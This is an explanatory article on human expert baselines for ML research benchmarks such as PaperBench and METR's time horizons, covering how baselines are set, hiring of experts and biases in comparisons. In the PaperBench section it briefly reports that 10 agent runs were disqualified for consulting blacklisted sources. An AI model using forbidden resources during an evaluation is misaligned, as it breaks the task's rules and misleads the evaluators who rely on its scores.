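# Human expert baselines for machine learning research tasks

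## What a human baseline is and what it is meant to show

A human baseline is the result people achieve on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's result on the same task. In machine learning (ML), the people are usually researchers or engineers, and the tasks come from their ordinary work, such as training a small model, making a training program faster, or reproducing a published paper's findings. AI companies, nonprofits and university groups give these tasks to AI models to learn how much ML research the models can do by themselves, because models that can do this research could speed up the development of better ones. A claim that a model "matches" or "beats" ML researchers depends on both the model's result and the human baseline, so an error in the baseline distorts the claim as much as an error in the model's result.

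### What a research task looks like

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common way of scoring. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares models with 24 experts at designing experiments, includes the full instructions for one unused task. The goal is to choose training text for a small language model. The pool holds about 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw web pages in nine languages, with news articles and encyclopedia entries mixed in among spam and cookie notices. The amount of text varies widely by language, with 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. Whoever attempts the task may pick 500 million tokens and decide their order.

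A fixed program then trains the model on the chosen text, and a scoring script measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text in each language. The score is the average over the nine languages, so a bad result in Zulu counts as much as an equally bad one in Mandarin. The budget is 40 GPU-hours, meaning 40 hours of use of one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Only the score on a "validation" set of text is visible during the work. The score on a separate "test" set decides the result and stays hidden, which makes it harder to tune a solution to the test data. The rules also forbid changing the training program or adding text from outside the pool.

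Most tasks in this field have a goal, some data or code to start from, a processor and a scoring rule, but they differ in how much they leave open. The 18 tasks of *FML-bench* (2026) come with working code for an existing method and a list of the files that may change, and each test of an idea must finish within 40 minutes on one processor. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark for replicating ML papers, supplies only a published paper and some clarifications, and forbids looking at the original code. Each submission must be a complete set of programs that reruns the paper's experiments. Another AI model grades it against a checklist written with one of the paper's authors.

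An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running code and using tools. On the web-text task, it would read the instructions, look at the data and start with a simple experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn's sample opening experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, filters nothing, and repeats the Zulu and Basque pages until their shares are full. The agent would then check the loss (the prediction error) for each language, change something, perhaps by dropping pages that look like spam, and train again. It would repeat this until the GPU-hours ran out and mark one result as final. Such a run is called an attempt, and a baseliner is a person who makes an attempt so that evaluators can compare agents with it. In TasteVal, the model under test only designs and interprets the experiments while a second model writes the code, whereas in PaperBench one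 agent does everything.

"Baseline" has a second meaning in ML papers, where it usually means an existing method that a new one should improve on. The baselines in FML-bench are of this kind, and nobody attempted the tasks to produce them.

### Three forms of human baseline

Evaluators state a human baseline as the score people reach in a fixed time, the time they need to reach a fixed result, or the cost of reaching that result. For example, suppose an engineer has eight hours to shorten a training program that takes 100 minutes, without making the trained model worse. Her time costs $100 an hour, and her experiments use two GPU-hours per hour of work at $3 each, so every hour costs $106. After five hours the program takes 80 minutes, and after eight it takes 70. An agent gets the program down to 80 minutes within one hour, for $60 in model and processor charges. It later reaches 78 minutes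 but improves no further, and by the end of its eight hours it has spent $200.

| Form of baseline | What the evaluator fixes | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Eight hours of work | 30% shorter | 22% shorter |
| Time | A program 20% shorter | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Cost | A program 20% shorter | $530 | $60 |

The engineer does better on the first row, while the agent is five times faster on the second and almost nine times cheaper on the third. All three rows describe the same two pieces of work, so an honest headline could be based on any of them.

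PaperBench reports its human baseline as a score. On three of its papers, people with or working towards ML doctorates earned 41.4% of the available marks after 48 hours of effort, taking the best of three attempts. On the same papers, o1, an OpenAI model of the time, earned 26.6%.

The best-known use of the time form is the "time horizon" of Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. They timed skilled people on software and ML tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted the curve

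p = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The method needs a pass or fail result, but research tasks often produce a continuous score. For RE-Bench, a set of ML engineering tasks all treated as eight hours long, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours, which turns a score baseline into a time baseline.

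The time a task takes humans is a reasonable but uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's public data on 228 tasks, finds that human time predicts fairly well which tasks are hard for agents, with a kink in the relation for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

The same calculation works for people who have AI help. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further), using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it provides no baseline for people working alone.

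For the cost form, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, and two interviews are little evidence for it. From this estimate METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent make equal progress. In the invented example, if the engineer's progress after the fifth hour was steady, she matched the agent's best result after about 5.6 hours, at a cost of about $590. The agent makes more progress on budgets smaller than that, and the engineer makes more on larger ones. METR interprets the results of RE-Bench and PaperBench as showing the same pattern.

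### Why a score needs a yardstick, and who relies on it

The best agent that Starace and colleagues tested on all 20 of their papers scored 21.0%. On a three-paper subset, trained people with two full days of work also scored well below 100%, and o1 scored about two-thirds as high as they did. Without this human baseline, 21.0% could look like a failure. Kwa and colleagues add that some benchmark makers choose questions that current models fail, which makes the models look weaker relative to people than they are. Models also soon score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, and a score on one can't be converted into a score on another. Hours of human work are a unit that can still be used after models reach the top of any one benchmark.

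Human baselines are scarce for ML research tasks. One review examined more than a hundred human baselines from across AI evaluation, but METR found that most benchmarks of AI research and development report either no human baseline or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, also describes comparisons with people as rare. The results that do exist can be hard to combine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that, in recent reports from developers, models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours on optimization problems but did badly on complex debugging, and that the two findings are hard to place on a common scale.

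AI developers need to compare models with human experts for their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated level of ability. Starace and colleagues offer PaperBench as a measure for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR thinks agents would meet many developers' definitions of "automated AI R&D" if they outperformed people at every budget across frontier AI research.

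Forecasters use the same numbers in models of how fast AI will improve. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how quickly models gain on the experts into one of these, the AI Futures Model, and its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that a different group of baseliners could change the measured growth rate. Naam objects to the whole practice in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that agents can handle in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google.

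Policymakers are a newer audience. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI argues that AI companies should be legally required to track and publish such indicators. The hours are estimates, so a regulator who received these figures would be relying on somebody's judgement of how long a person would have taken.

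### The argument behind "the agent matches ML researchers"

An evaluation scores an agent and some people. Concluding from equal scores that the agent matches ML researchers at the task requires six premises.

1. **The people were experts.** If they were beginners, or specialists in some other field, the agent has matched beginners or outsiders and the claim overrates it.
2. **They tried hard.** A baseliner who stops early because the pay is the same either way leaves a score that is too easy to beat.
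3. **They had enough time.** Because agents tend to lead early and people later, a short limit can stop the clock while the agent is still in front.
4. **They knew enough at the start.** If baseliners spend their first hours learning unfamiliar code, the baseline overstates how long the work takes a researcher who already knows it.
5. **People and agent worked under comparable rules.** If one side had better tools, more computing power or a helpful assistant, the gap between the scores partly measures the help and may favour either side.
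6. **The human number compared is the right one.** Setting the agent against the average person makes success easier, and setting its typical run against the best of many people makes it harder, with no change in what anybody did.

If any of the first four premises fails, people look worse than researchers are, which makes the agent look better by comparison. A failure of either of the last two can bias the comparison in either direction. These directions matter when several premises are doubtful at once. Weak effort and unfamiliar code both lower human scores, so their effects add up, but an assistant that only the people could use might hide both.

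The error can be large. If the engineer in the invented example had spent three of her first five hours reading the program, a colleague who already knew it would have needed two hours, and the agent's lead would shrink from fivefold to twofold. Kwa and colleagues found a much wider gap in METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The same agent runs therefore support a claim of parity with the contractors but refute a claim of parity with the maintainers.

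Evaluators also disagree about what premise 5 requires. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and outside tools as the AI system. In AppSci-Bench, the two baseliners on each task could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with the model Opus 4.8, so their scores measure people working with AI. Jaffe and Sherburn barred AI help in designing and interpreting experiments, and had the same AI model write the code for both people and agents. The AppSci-Bench baseline shows whether an agent can replace a professional who has AI assistance, while Jaffe and Sherburn's comes closer to comparing the judgement of people and agents.

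AppSci-Bench also illustrates premise 6. Its agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but was at or below both on only three. An evaluator who used the weaker attempt as the human baseline would have made the agent look better.

A reader can check the premises only if the evaluators disclose enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under, or to explain why there was no human baseline. The same disclosures for an ML task would let a reader check much of premises 1 and 5, though qualifications reveal little about effort.

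Even together, the six premises support a conclusion only about the task that the people and the agent attempted. Tasks that a script can score in minutes leave out much of what researchers do, including choosing a problem worth solving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on that wider work. It gave them the questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

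## PaperBench's human trial, from hiring to grading

For PaperBench's human trial, Starace and colleagues chose 4 of the benchmark's 20 papers and planned three independent attempts at each. Twelve attempts began, four continued past the first week, and only three reached 48 hours. The published human score of 41.4% comes from those three attempts.

### Hiring people and giving them papers

The eight participants came from ML doctoral programmes at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and TU Wien. Each had passed a CV screen and then a technical test on ML and git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The test probably covered git because PaperBench accepts only a git repository and the evaluators delete any file not recorded in it, so a careless participant could lose marks for a mistake unrelated to research.

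The four papers covered different areas of machine learning. *All-in-one simulation-based inference* is about working out the hidden settings of a scientific simulator from its output. A reinforcement learning paper, abbreviated FRE, is about training a system without a fixed goal so that it can take on new goals later. *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* is about making language models follow their instructions more closely, and *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* is about adjusting a trained model to unfamiliar data with little computation. Participants got the papers they felt most confident about replicating. Eight people made twelve attempts, so some must have taken on more than one paper.

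The human participants received almost the same instructions as the agents, plus notes on setting up the machine. They had to replicate the paper's core contributions but could ignore experiments that appear only in an appendix. Partial work earns partial credit, so they had to decide what to do first. PaperBench withholds the grading checklist during an attempt, so candidates have to guess from the paper what will earn marks.

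Each participant worked with one Nvidia A10 GPU, the same kind the agents had, except in four attempts where no A10 was available and the participant got a faster A100. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline reflects the performance of people working with the AI help of the time. They could use any resource except the websites on each paper's blacklist, mainly the authors' own code and other replications. Starace and colleagues enforced this rule for the agents with a program that searched the logs for blacklisted addresses, which led them to disqualify 10 of 646 runs and score them zero. They describe no such check for the human participants.

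### Four weeks and a timesheet

Participants worked part-time and had four weeks. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

Participants recorded their hours on timesheets, including time when experiments ran unattended. Someone who spent three hours writing a training program and then left it running overnight for 14 hours would record 17 hours. So 48 recorded hours may involve much less than 48 hours of labour. The same rule applies to agents, whose time limit includes the time their programs take to run.

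Starace and colleagues also used the timesheets to measure progress over time. They saved copies of each submission at various points in the logged hours and graded every copy, instead of giving each submission a single final score.

### From a folder of code to a percentage

Grading starts on a fresh machine with an A10 GPU. The evaluators copy the submission there and run one script from it, which must reproduce the paper's results from scratch. This guards against candidates who type the paper's numbers into a file. A submission without the script can earn marks only for its code.

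The checklist for each paper is a tree whose lowest branches are pass-or-fail requirements. Of the FRE paper's 437 requirements, 306 cover whether the code implements something correctly, 124 cover whether the script ran it, and 7 cover whether the results agree with the paper's. One code requirement is that a part of the model sorts its input into 32 bins by a particular formula. Each higher branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a submission meets one of two equally weighted requirements, the branch above them scores 50%. If the branch next to it scores zero and carries a quarter of their combined weight, the two together give 37.5%.

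Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge instead. For each requirement, the model is given the paper and the most relevant files, and grades the requirement pass or fail. This costs about $66 per submission, against $1,200 for a person working 12 hours at $100 an hour. To test the judge, they compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49, o3-mini scored 0.83. It did best on results (0.94) and worst on code (0.72).

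The same judge graded people and agents, so its mistakes distort the comparison only if they affect one group more than the other. Starace and colleagues report the judge's accuracy by type of requirement but not by whether a person or an agent wrote the submission, so this remains possible.

### A slow start and a late lead

On the three papers with a full 48 hours of human work, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. These scores are shares of the weighted checklist. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reported the best agent's score as a "21 percent success rate", which makes it sound as if the agent replicated about one paper in five. No agent or person came near replicating a whole paper.

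People met 72.4% of the requirements for writing code, 20.4% of those for running it, and 8.9% of those for matching the paper's results. In two days, a trained person could write most of a paper's code but could reproduce few of its results. On the same three measures, o1 scored 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4% across all 20 papers, with 36 hours for each. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most of them repeated very few of the experiments.

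Starace and colleagues graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score rose little after the first hour. The ML PhDs started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. An evaluator who had given everyone six hours would have reported that o1 beats ML PhDs at replicating papers. The exact time of the crossover is uncertain because o1 was not graded between 12 and 36 hours, but its score changed so little over time that this hardly matters.

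### Which side the design favours

The choice that most favored the human participants was comparing their best of three attempts with the agent's average. Starace and colleagues list all three of o1's ordinary 12-hour runs on every paper, so the size of this advantage can be estimated. On the three papers in the human baseline, o1 averaged 20.0% across all its runs and 25.6% when only the best run on each paper is counted. If its longer runs varied as much, counting only the best would raise o1's score from 26.6% to about 32%.

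The agent also had less time than the people, 36 hours against 48, which again favours the people, though not by much in o1's case. Across all 20 papers, o1 scored 24.4% with 12 hours and 26.0% with 36, so another 12 hours would probably have added a point at most. The same gap could seriously distort the comparison for an agent that keeps improving with more time.

Faster GPUs gave some participants a small advantage. Starace and colleagues expect the effect to be insignificant because every submission, human or not, ran on an A10 for grading. But that equalized only the grading step. Unattended runs counted as work time, so a participant with an A100 got more experiments into each logged hour. Only four of the twelve attempts had an A100, though, and those four may have been among the eight that stopped after a week.

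Dropping everyone but the leader after a week works the other way, in the agent's favour. The 41.4% is probably lower than a true best of three, because someone who spent the first week reading carefully might have overtaken the early leader by the fourth. This could easily have happened, since people's scores rose slowly in the early hours. The 41.4% still overstates what a typical PhD student would score, because it comes from whoever led after a week.

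The result excludes the test-time adaptation paper because the attempt on it ended at 24 hours. Starace and colleagues don't explain why it ended then. Leaving it out probably favours people. They were only just catching up with o1 by that point, so a 24-hour score would have pulled their average towards the agent's. o1 also scored higher on this paper, with 23.4% in its 12-hour runs, than on the other three taken together.

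People also scored higher because they could choose papers they felt sure of, while the agent could not choose. Letting people choose is defensible if the baseline should represent specialists, since researchers mostly work on what they know, but the resulting scores don't show how well any ML PhD would do on any ML paper.

The choice of scaffold, the software that feeds a model its instructions and runs its commands, clearly helped the agent. Starace and colleagues had two scaffolds. BasicAgent let a model end its run early, which o1 often did, while IterativeAgent kept it working until time ran out. On the three papers, o1 averaged 6.9% with BasicAgent and 20.0% with IterativeAgent, and the long run used IterativeAgent. Against o1 with BasicAgent, people would have scored about six times as high, and most of the difference would have come from the scaffold.

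Overall, the trial's design favors the humans. Correcting for the best-of-three rule and the shorter run would shrink their lead over o1 from about 15 points to perhaps 8. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the lead, because there are only three human submissions, one per paper.

The same agent's scores varied widely from run to run. On the simulation paper, o1's three 12-hour runs scored 4.3%, 18.2% and 22.0%. If people vary half as much, a different set of three finishers could have changed the human score of 41.4% by several points in either direction.

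### Later agents on the same papers

Later work often compares an agent's score on all 20 papers with the human score on three. The introduction to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares 21% for the best agent with 41% for "top ML PhDs". The mismatch matters little here, because the agent that scored 21%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averages 19.4% on the same three papers.

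*DeepCode* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that its system for planning, writing and checking code from a paper averaged 75.9% on the same three papers, against 72.4% for people. The 72.4% covers only code requirements, the one part of the task people did fairly well. *DeepCode* uses a version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, so its result has no bearing on the 41.4%.

The claim that DeepCode beat the human experts is weak even if it is limited to writing code. DeepCode's 3.5-point lead is smaller than the stated 4.5-point margin on its score. The lead also depends on the kind of requirement that o3-mini, which graded both sides, gets wrong most often. The people had to divide their hours between writing code and running experiments, while DeepCode only had to write code. However, DeepCode's score is an average of three runs and the human score is the best of three, so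 a comparison of averages would probably favour DeepCode more. The fairest reading is that by late 2025 an agent could write replication code about as well as the best of three PhD-level researchers who were also trying to make it run.

Chen and colleagues list full-task scores for each paper. They tested their own system, AiScientist, with two models, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. The averages below are calculated from the scores on the three papers that people finished.

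| Agent | Tested by | All-in-one | FRE | Stay on Topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 hours | Starace and colleagues | 24.8% | 22.7% | 10.8% | 19.4% |
| o1, 12 hours | Starace and colleagues | 14.8% | 31.3% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5, 24 hours | Chen and colleagues | 49.5% | 29.0% | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, 24 hours | Chen and colleagues | 52.9% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 33.1% |
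| AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash, 24 hours | Chen and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.2% | 20.1% | 33.9% |

All three newer agents scored 7 to 10 points below the human score of 41.4%. They had half as many hours as the people, and might have gained more from extra time than o1 did. On a separate set of data-science competitions, Chen and colleagues found that AiScientist started slowly but kept improving after Codex had levelled off. However, a Codex attempt cost only $33 on average across the 20 papers. At $50 an hour, 48 logged hours of a researcher's time would cost $2,400, so Codex reached four-fifths of the human score for under 2% of the money.

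The comparison has a flaw that can't be corrected from the published scores, because the two studies used different judges and have no model in common that would show how far those judges differ. Chen and colleagues graded with GPT-5.4, while o3-mini graded the human submissions. On the FRE paper, Codex with GPT-5.5 got less than half the marks that the much older o1 had received from o3-mini, which hints that the judges do differ. That result could be bad luck, since Chen and colleagues give no error margins for PaperBench and cite the $832 cost of grading all 20 papers as a limit on repetition. GPT-5.4 could also be the stricter judge, in which case the human submissions would lose marks too and the remaining gap might shrink or vanish. Regrading the three human submissions with GPT-5.4 would do much to settle this, and would cost roughly $125 if they cost as much to grade as the average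 paper.

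## Who counts as an expert

PaperBench's human score came from doctoral students who had passed a technical test. Another evaluator might have hired engineers with ten years of experience, former OpenAI staff, or anyone who could solve a sample problem quickly. Each group could count as ML experts, but they would probably have set different baselines. A claim that an agent matches experts therefore depends on how the evaluator defined "expert".

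### Five tests of expertise

The most familiar test of expertise is a credential, which in ML usually means a doctorate. A doctorate shows that someone spent years on research and satisfied examiners, but not what they can do now. Some ML doctorates consist mostly of mathematical proofs, and any finished before 2017 predates the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Evaluators seldom rely on the degree alone. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biosecurity-relevant biology tasks, required either a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, 74.4% of the "expert-level" baseline participants had doctorates and 7.7% had only a bachelor's degree.

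Evaluators also judge expertise by employer. In ML, they most value experience at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. These companies' job interviews already test skill, and their staff know unpublished methods. But they also employ people who build websites and payment systems, and their researchers specialize. A researcher who has spent three years there cleaning training text may never have used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

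A narrower test is whether someone has published in the task's own area. *HARPA* (2025), a system that proposes research ideas, used 12 experts in its human evaluation and required each to share a Google Scholar profile (a public list of an academic's papers) or similar evidence. Such a profile shows that someone has published, but the evaluator still has to check the subject of the papers. HARPA's experts worked on subjects as far apart as low-resource languages and deep reinforcement learning. The test also excludes some good people, such as engineers who make training programs faster but publish nothing. SciPredict gave each person questions from their own subfield and did not use publications to match people to tasks.

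Expertise can be measured by years of practice, which are easy to count. *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work from many occupations, required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management, and its experts averaged 14 years. *APEX-Agents* (2026), whose contributors included former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, reports a mean of 12.9 years. Few people could have that much experience in language-model research, because the field in its present form is less than ten years old.

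The last criterion is passing a skill test before the real task. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated job advert, told applicants they needed no "legible credentials" if they did well on a sample task, which METR expected to take 15 minutes to 8 hours. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, screened contributors with an exam in their field and then a trial under the same instructions as the real work.

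A skill test is the most direct of the five, provided it resembles the task. An hour-long coding test reveals little about whether someone would choose good experiments during a week-long project, and a test long enough to find out would cost about as much as the baseline. A hard test also narrows the group that the baseline represents. If one applicant in ten passes, the baseline represents only the top tenth of applicants, and an agent that scores below it may still easily beat the average applicant.

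The tests often disagree. The table applies them to three invented people, each with a different task.

| Person and task | ML doctorate | Frontier laboratory | Published in the task's area | Five years' practice | General ML coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision researcher, speeding up a reinforcement learning system | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Competition champion, choosing training text for a language model | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
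| Self-taught speedrunner, training a small language model quickly | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The vision researcher passes four tests but is a poor choice for her task. Suppose the system learns by playing simulated games, and she has to make it play more games per hour. In her own work the graphics processor usually limits speed, but here the delay may come from running the games and copying their results. A specialist would look there first, while she might need hours to find the problem. Her result would be a fair measure of how a strong ML researcher does outside her own field, but using it as a baseline for reinforcement learning engineers would make the agent look better than it should.

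The competition champion is harder to judge. ML competitions usually score entries on hidden data, so he has learned to tell a real improvement from one that only fits the data he can see. That skill is useful on the web-text task in TasteVal, which also hides its final score. However, he has never trained a language model, and he doesn't know which web pages make good training data or how many times a model can usefully train on the same Zulu text. He might beat some specialists or lose to all of them, and only a sample task of the same kind would show which.

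The speedrunner has made several successful contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. He passes only one of the five tests, but he is the best qualified of the three for this task. The most informative evidence of expertise is past work, published or not, that closely resembles the task. Evaluators rely on degrees, employers and years of experience because they can check them on a CV in minutes.

### The group a claim is about

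The reference population is the group of people whose performance a human baseline is meant to represent. For an ML task, it could be typical ML engineers, specialists in the task's area, or the best researchers in the world. Suppose a typical engineer needs eight hours for a task, a specialist three, and one of the world's best an hour and a half. An agent that does work of the same quality in four hours is twice as fast as the typical engineer but slower than the specialist, so whether it is "faster than ML researchers" depends on which researchers are meant.

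Testing more people from one group doesn't show how a different group would perform. If an evaluator picks three ML engineers at random for each task, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Hiring thirty would give a precise estimate of the typical engineer's performance, but little information about the best engineers.

Whether a result against one group of experts applies to other groups depends on who won. An agent that beats the best specialists at a task would almost certainly beat typical engineers too, but one that loses to the specialists might still beat typical engineers. A loss to a weak group is strong evidence that the agent would also lose to stronger groups, while a win shows little about how it would do against anyone else.

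METR states its reference population more openly than most evaluators do. On the page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could finish in two hours. Kwa and colleagues add that METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their skill makes tasks look shorter, while their lack of context has the opposite effect, and the net effect must vary by task. METR's time estimates therefore describe very able people in their first days on a job, a rather unusual group.

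Much of that detail is lost when people summarize the result as the length of task that "humans" complete. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a few people from one social network can't represent humanity. He is right about the wording, although few readers will take "humans" to include people who can't program. The more important uncertainty is which professionals the number describes.

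The reference population for a given job title can also change over time. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that professional software developers "untouched by AI" are already hard to find and no longer represent the average productive developer. The same is probably true of ML engineers, so a baseline from people who work without AI may describe the profession as it was a few years ago.

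### How evaluators find baseliners

Evaluators find many baseliners through people they already know. Most of the tasks longer than a minute that METR uses to measure time horizons come from HCAST, its own set of software tasks. According to Witkin, who draws on the HCAST paper, 140 people made 563 attempts at these tasks, and METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

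Kwa and colleagues describe the resulting pool as skilled professionals in software engineering, ML and cybersecurity. Most attended a top-100 university, and they average about five years of relevant experience. The ML and cybersecurity professionals have less experience than the software engineers, so the average overstates the experience of the ML professionals, who matter most for claims about ML research. The time-horizon paper uses more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours of work. Of these, 558 are attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those succeeded.

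METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that it always succeeded. The HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, states that baseliners sometimes had tasks "only loosely aligned" with their expertise. The vision researcher's problem therefore occurs in METR's data, though neither source reports how often.

Some evaluators ask their contacts to refer other experts. Xpertbench combined direct registration with peer referrals and partnerships with outside vendors. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task whose contributor had to recruit his own playtester, a person who tries out a task before its release. No baseliner ever completed the task, so METR used this one person in place of a reference population, estimating the task's length mainly from the hours the playtester reported.

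Personal contacts are a natural way to find scarce specialists, but acquaintances tend to have similar educations and jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which jobs AI could take over, recruited its ordinary workers mostly through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, including 1,060 from Prolific. It found its 52 AI experts, who ranged from doctoral students to professors, by word of mouth. METR's advert was open to people without credentials, yet most of its pool had attended elite universities, probably in large part because METR relied on staff networks.

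Talent marketplaces, which match freelancers with companies, reach further. Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, an undated advert from one of these companies, looks for people to attempt ML research tasks under fixed limits on time and computing. Applicants need all of the following:

- at least three years of ML experience, including time in a doctoral programme but not earlier study
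- a degree from a top-100 university, or a job at a large technology company such as Google or a comparable firm
- experience with a major ML programming framework, such as PyTorch
- strong practical experience in at least one of five areas: training language models from scratch, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, building text datasets, or designing model architectures

Successful applicants start with a work trial, a real task they do while recording their screen, and then commit to at least 20 hours a week.

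The advert combines four of the five tests and leaves out publications. The vision researcher would probably qualify, because designing image models counts as architecture work, and under the advert's terms Mercor could still give her reinforcement learning tasks. The competition champion would probably be rejected for lacking experience in the five areas. The speedrunner has exactly the experience that the first area calls for, but if his CV lists no famous university or employer, he would be rejected before the trial, which could have revealed his skill.

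The required hours also affect who applies. Someone with a full-time research job can't easily spare 20 hours a week, but a doctoral student, a freelancer or a person between jobs might be able to. METR advertised for only 16 hours of work in total before the end of January, at times the contractor chose, which suits employed people better.

Staff of frontier laboratories are likely to be the hardest to recruit. Their time is expensive, and their employers have good reason to forbid outside work on tasks that resemble their own unpublished research. Former staff are easier to recruit, and Jaffe and Sherburn hired some people who had recently worked at such companies. An AI developer can also test its own employees, but then the company making claims about its model also chooses the people the model is compared with.

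These biases can push the comparison in either direction. A pool without frontier laboratory staff makes the agent look better if the claim is about those laboratories, while a pool from elite universities makes it look worse if the claim is about typical software engineers. Reusing the same people also means that one baseliner's weakness affects several tasks. METR (2026), in a note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, reports that adding random noise to the baseline times made little difference to the results. This suggests that chance differences between individuals matter little, but the test can't reveal a weakness that the whole pool shares.

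### Typical researcher or top researcher

Evaluators disagree about whether an agent should have to match a typical researcher or a top one. The best argument for the typical researcher is that a company deciding whether to use an agent will compare it with whoever it could otherwise hire, who is rarely a top researcher. Typical researchers are also easier to measure, because an evaluator can recruit enough of them to get a stable average. A baseline from top researchers depends heavily on which ones agree to take part.

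A stable human baseline is especially useful for tracking progress. The METR note argues that the growth rate of time horizons matters more than the exact horizon of any model. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if horizons double roughly every seven months, halving the horizon would delay the forecast date of AI that can do month-long tasks by only about 0.6 years. At that rate, correcting for a pool that was five times too slow would delay the date by about 1.4 years.

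The case for using top researchers as the baseline is strongest when the concern is that AI will speed up AI research. Staff at a few companies do much of the frontier work, and an agent that beats contractors but not those staff can't simply replace them. The METR note concedes that top engineers, such as employees of these companies, would be faster than METR's pool, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

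Witkin makes a related case for specialists, famous or not. He quotes the HCAST team's remark that people at work mostly attempt tasks they are confident of completing. He argues that if a task takes a METR baseliner five hours but a person with the right expertise one hour, the five-hour figure misleads readers about how well a model could replace engineers. Specialists may also be better judges of the work. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade fixes to METR's software, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors.

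The choice of experts can determine what a study concludes about agents' current abilities. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, calculates a time horizon from the point where the agent's results and people's intersect. If better-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, would drop to 35.9 minutes, far from human level. The projected date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026. More skilled people would have the same effect on the calculation as more motivated ones. The argument that the trend is robust therefore does little to support a claim that an agent matches ML researchers now.

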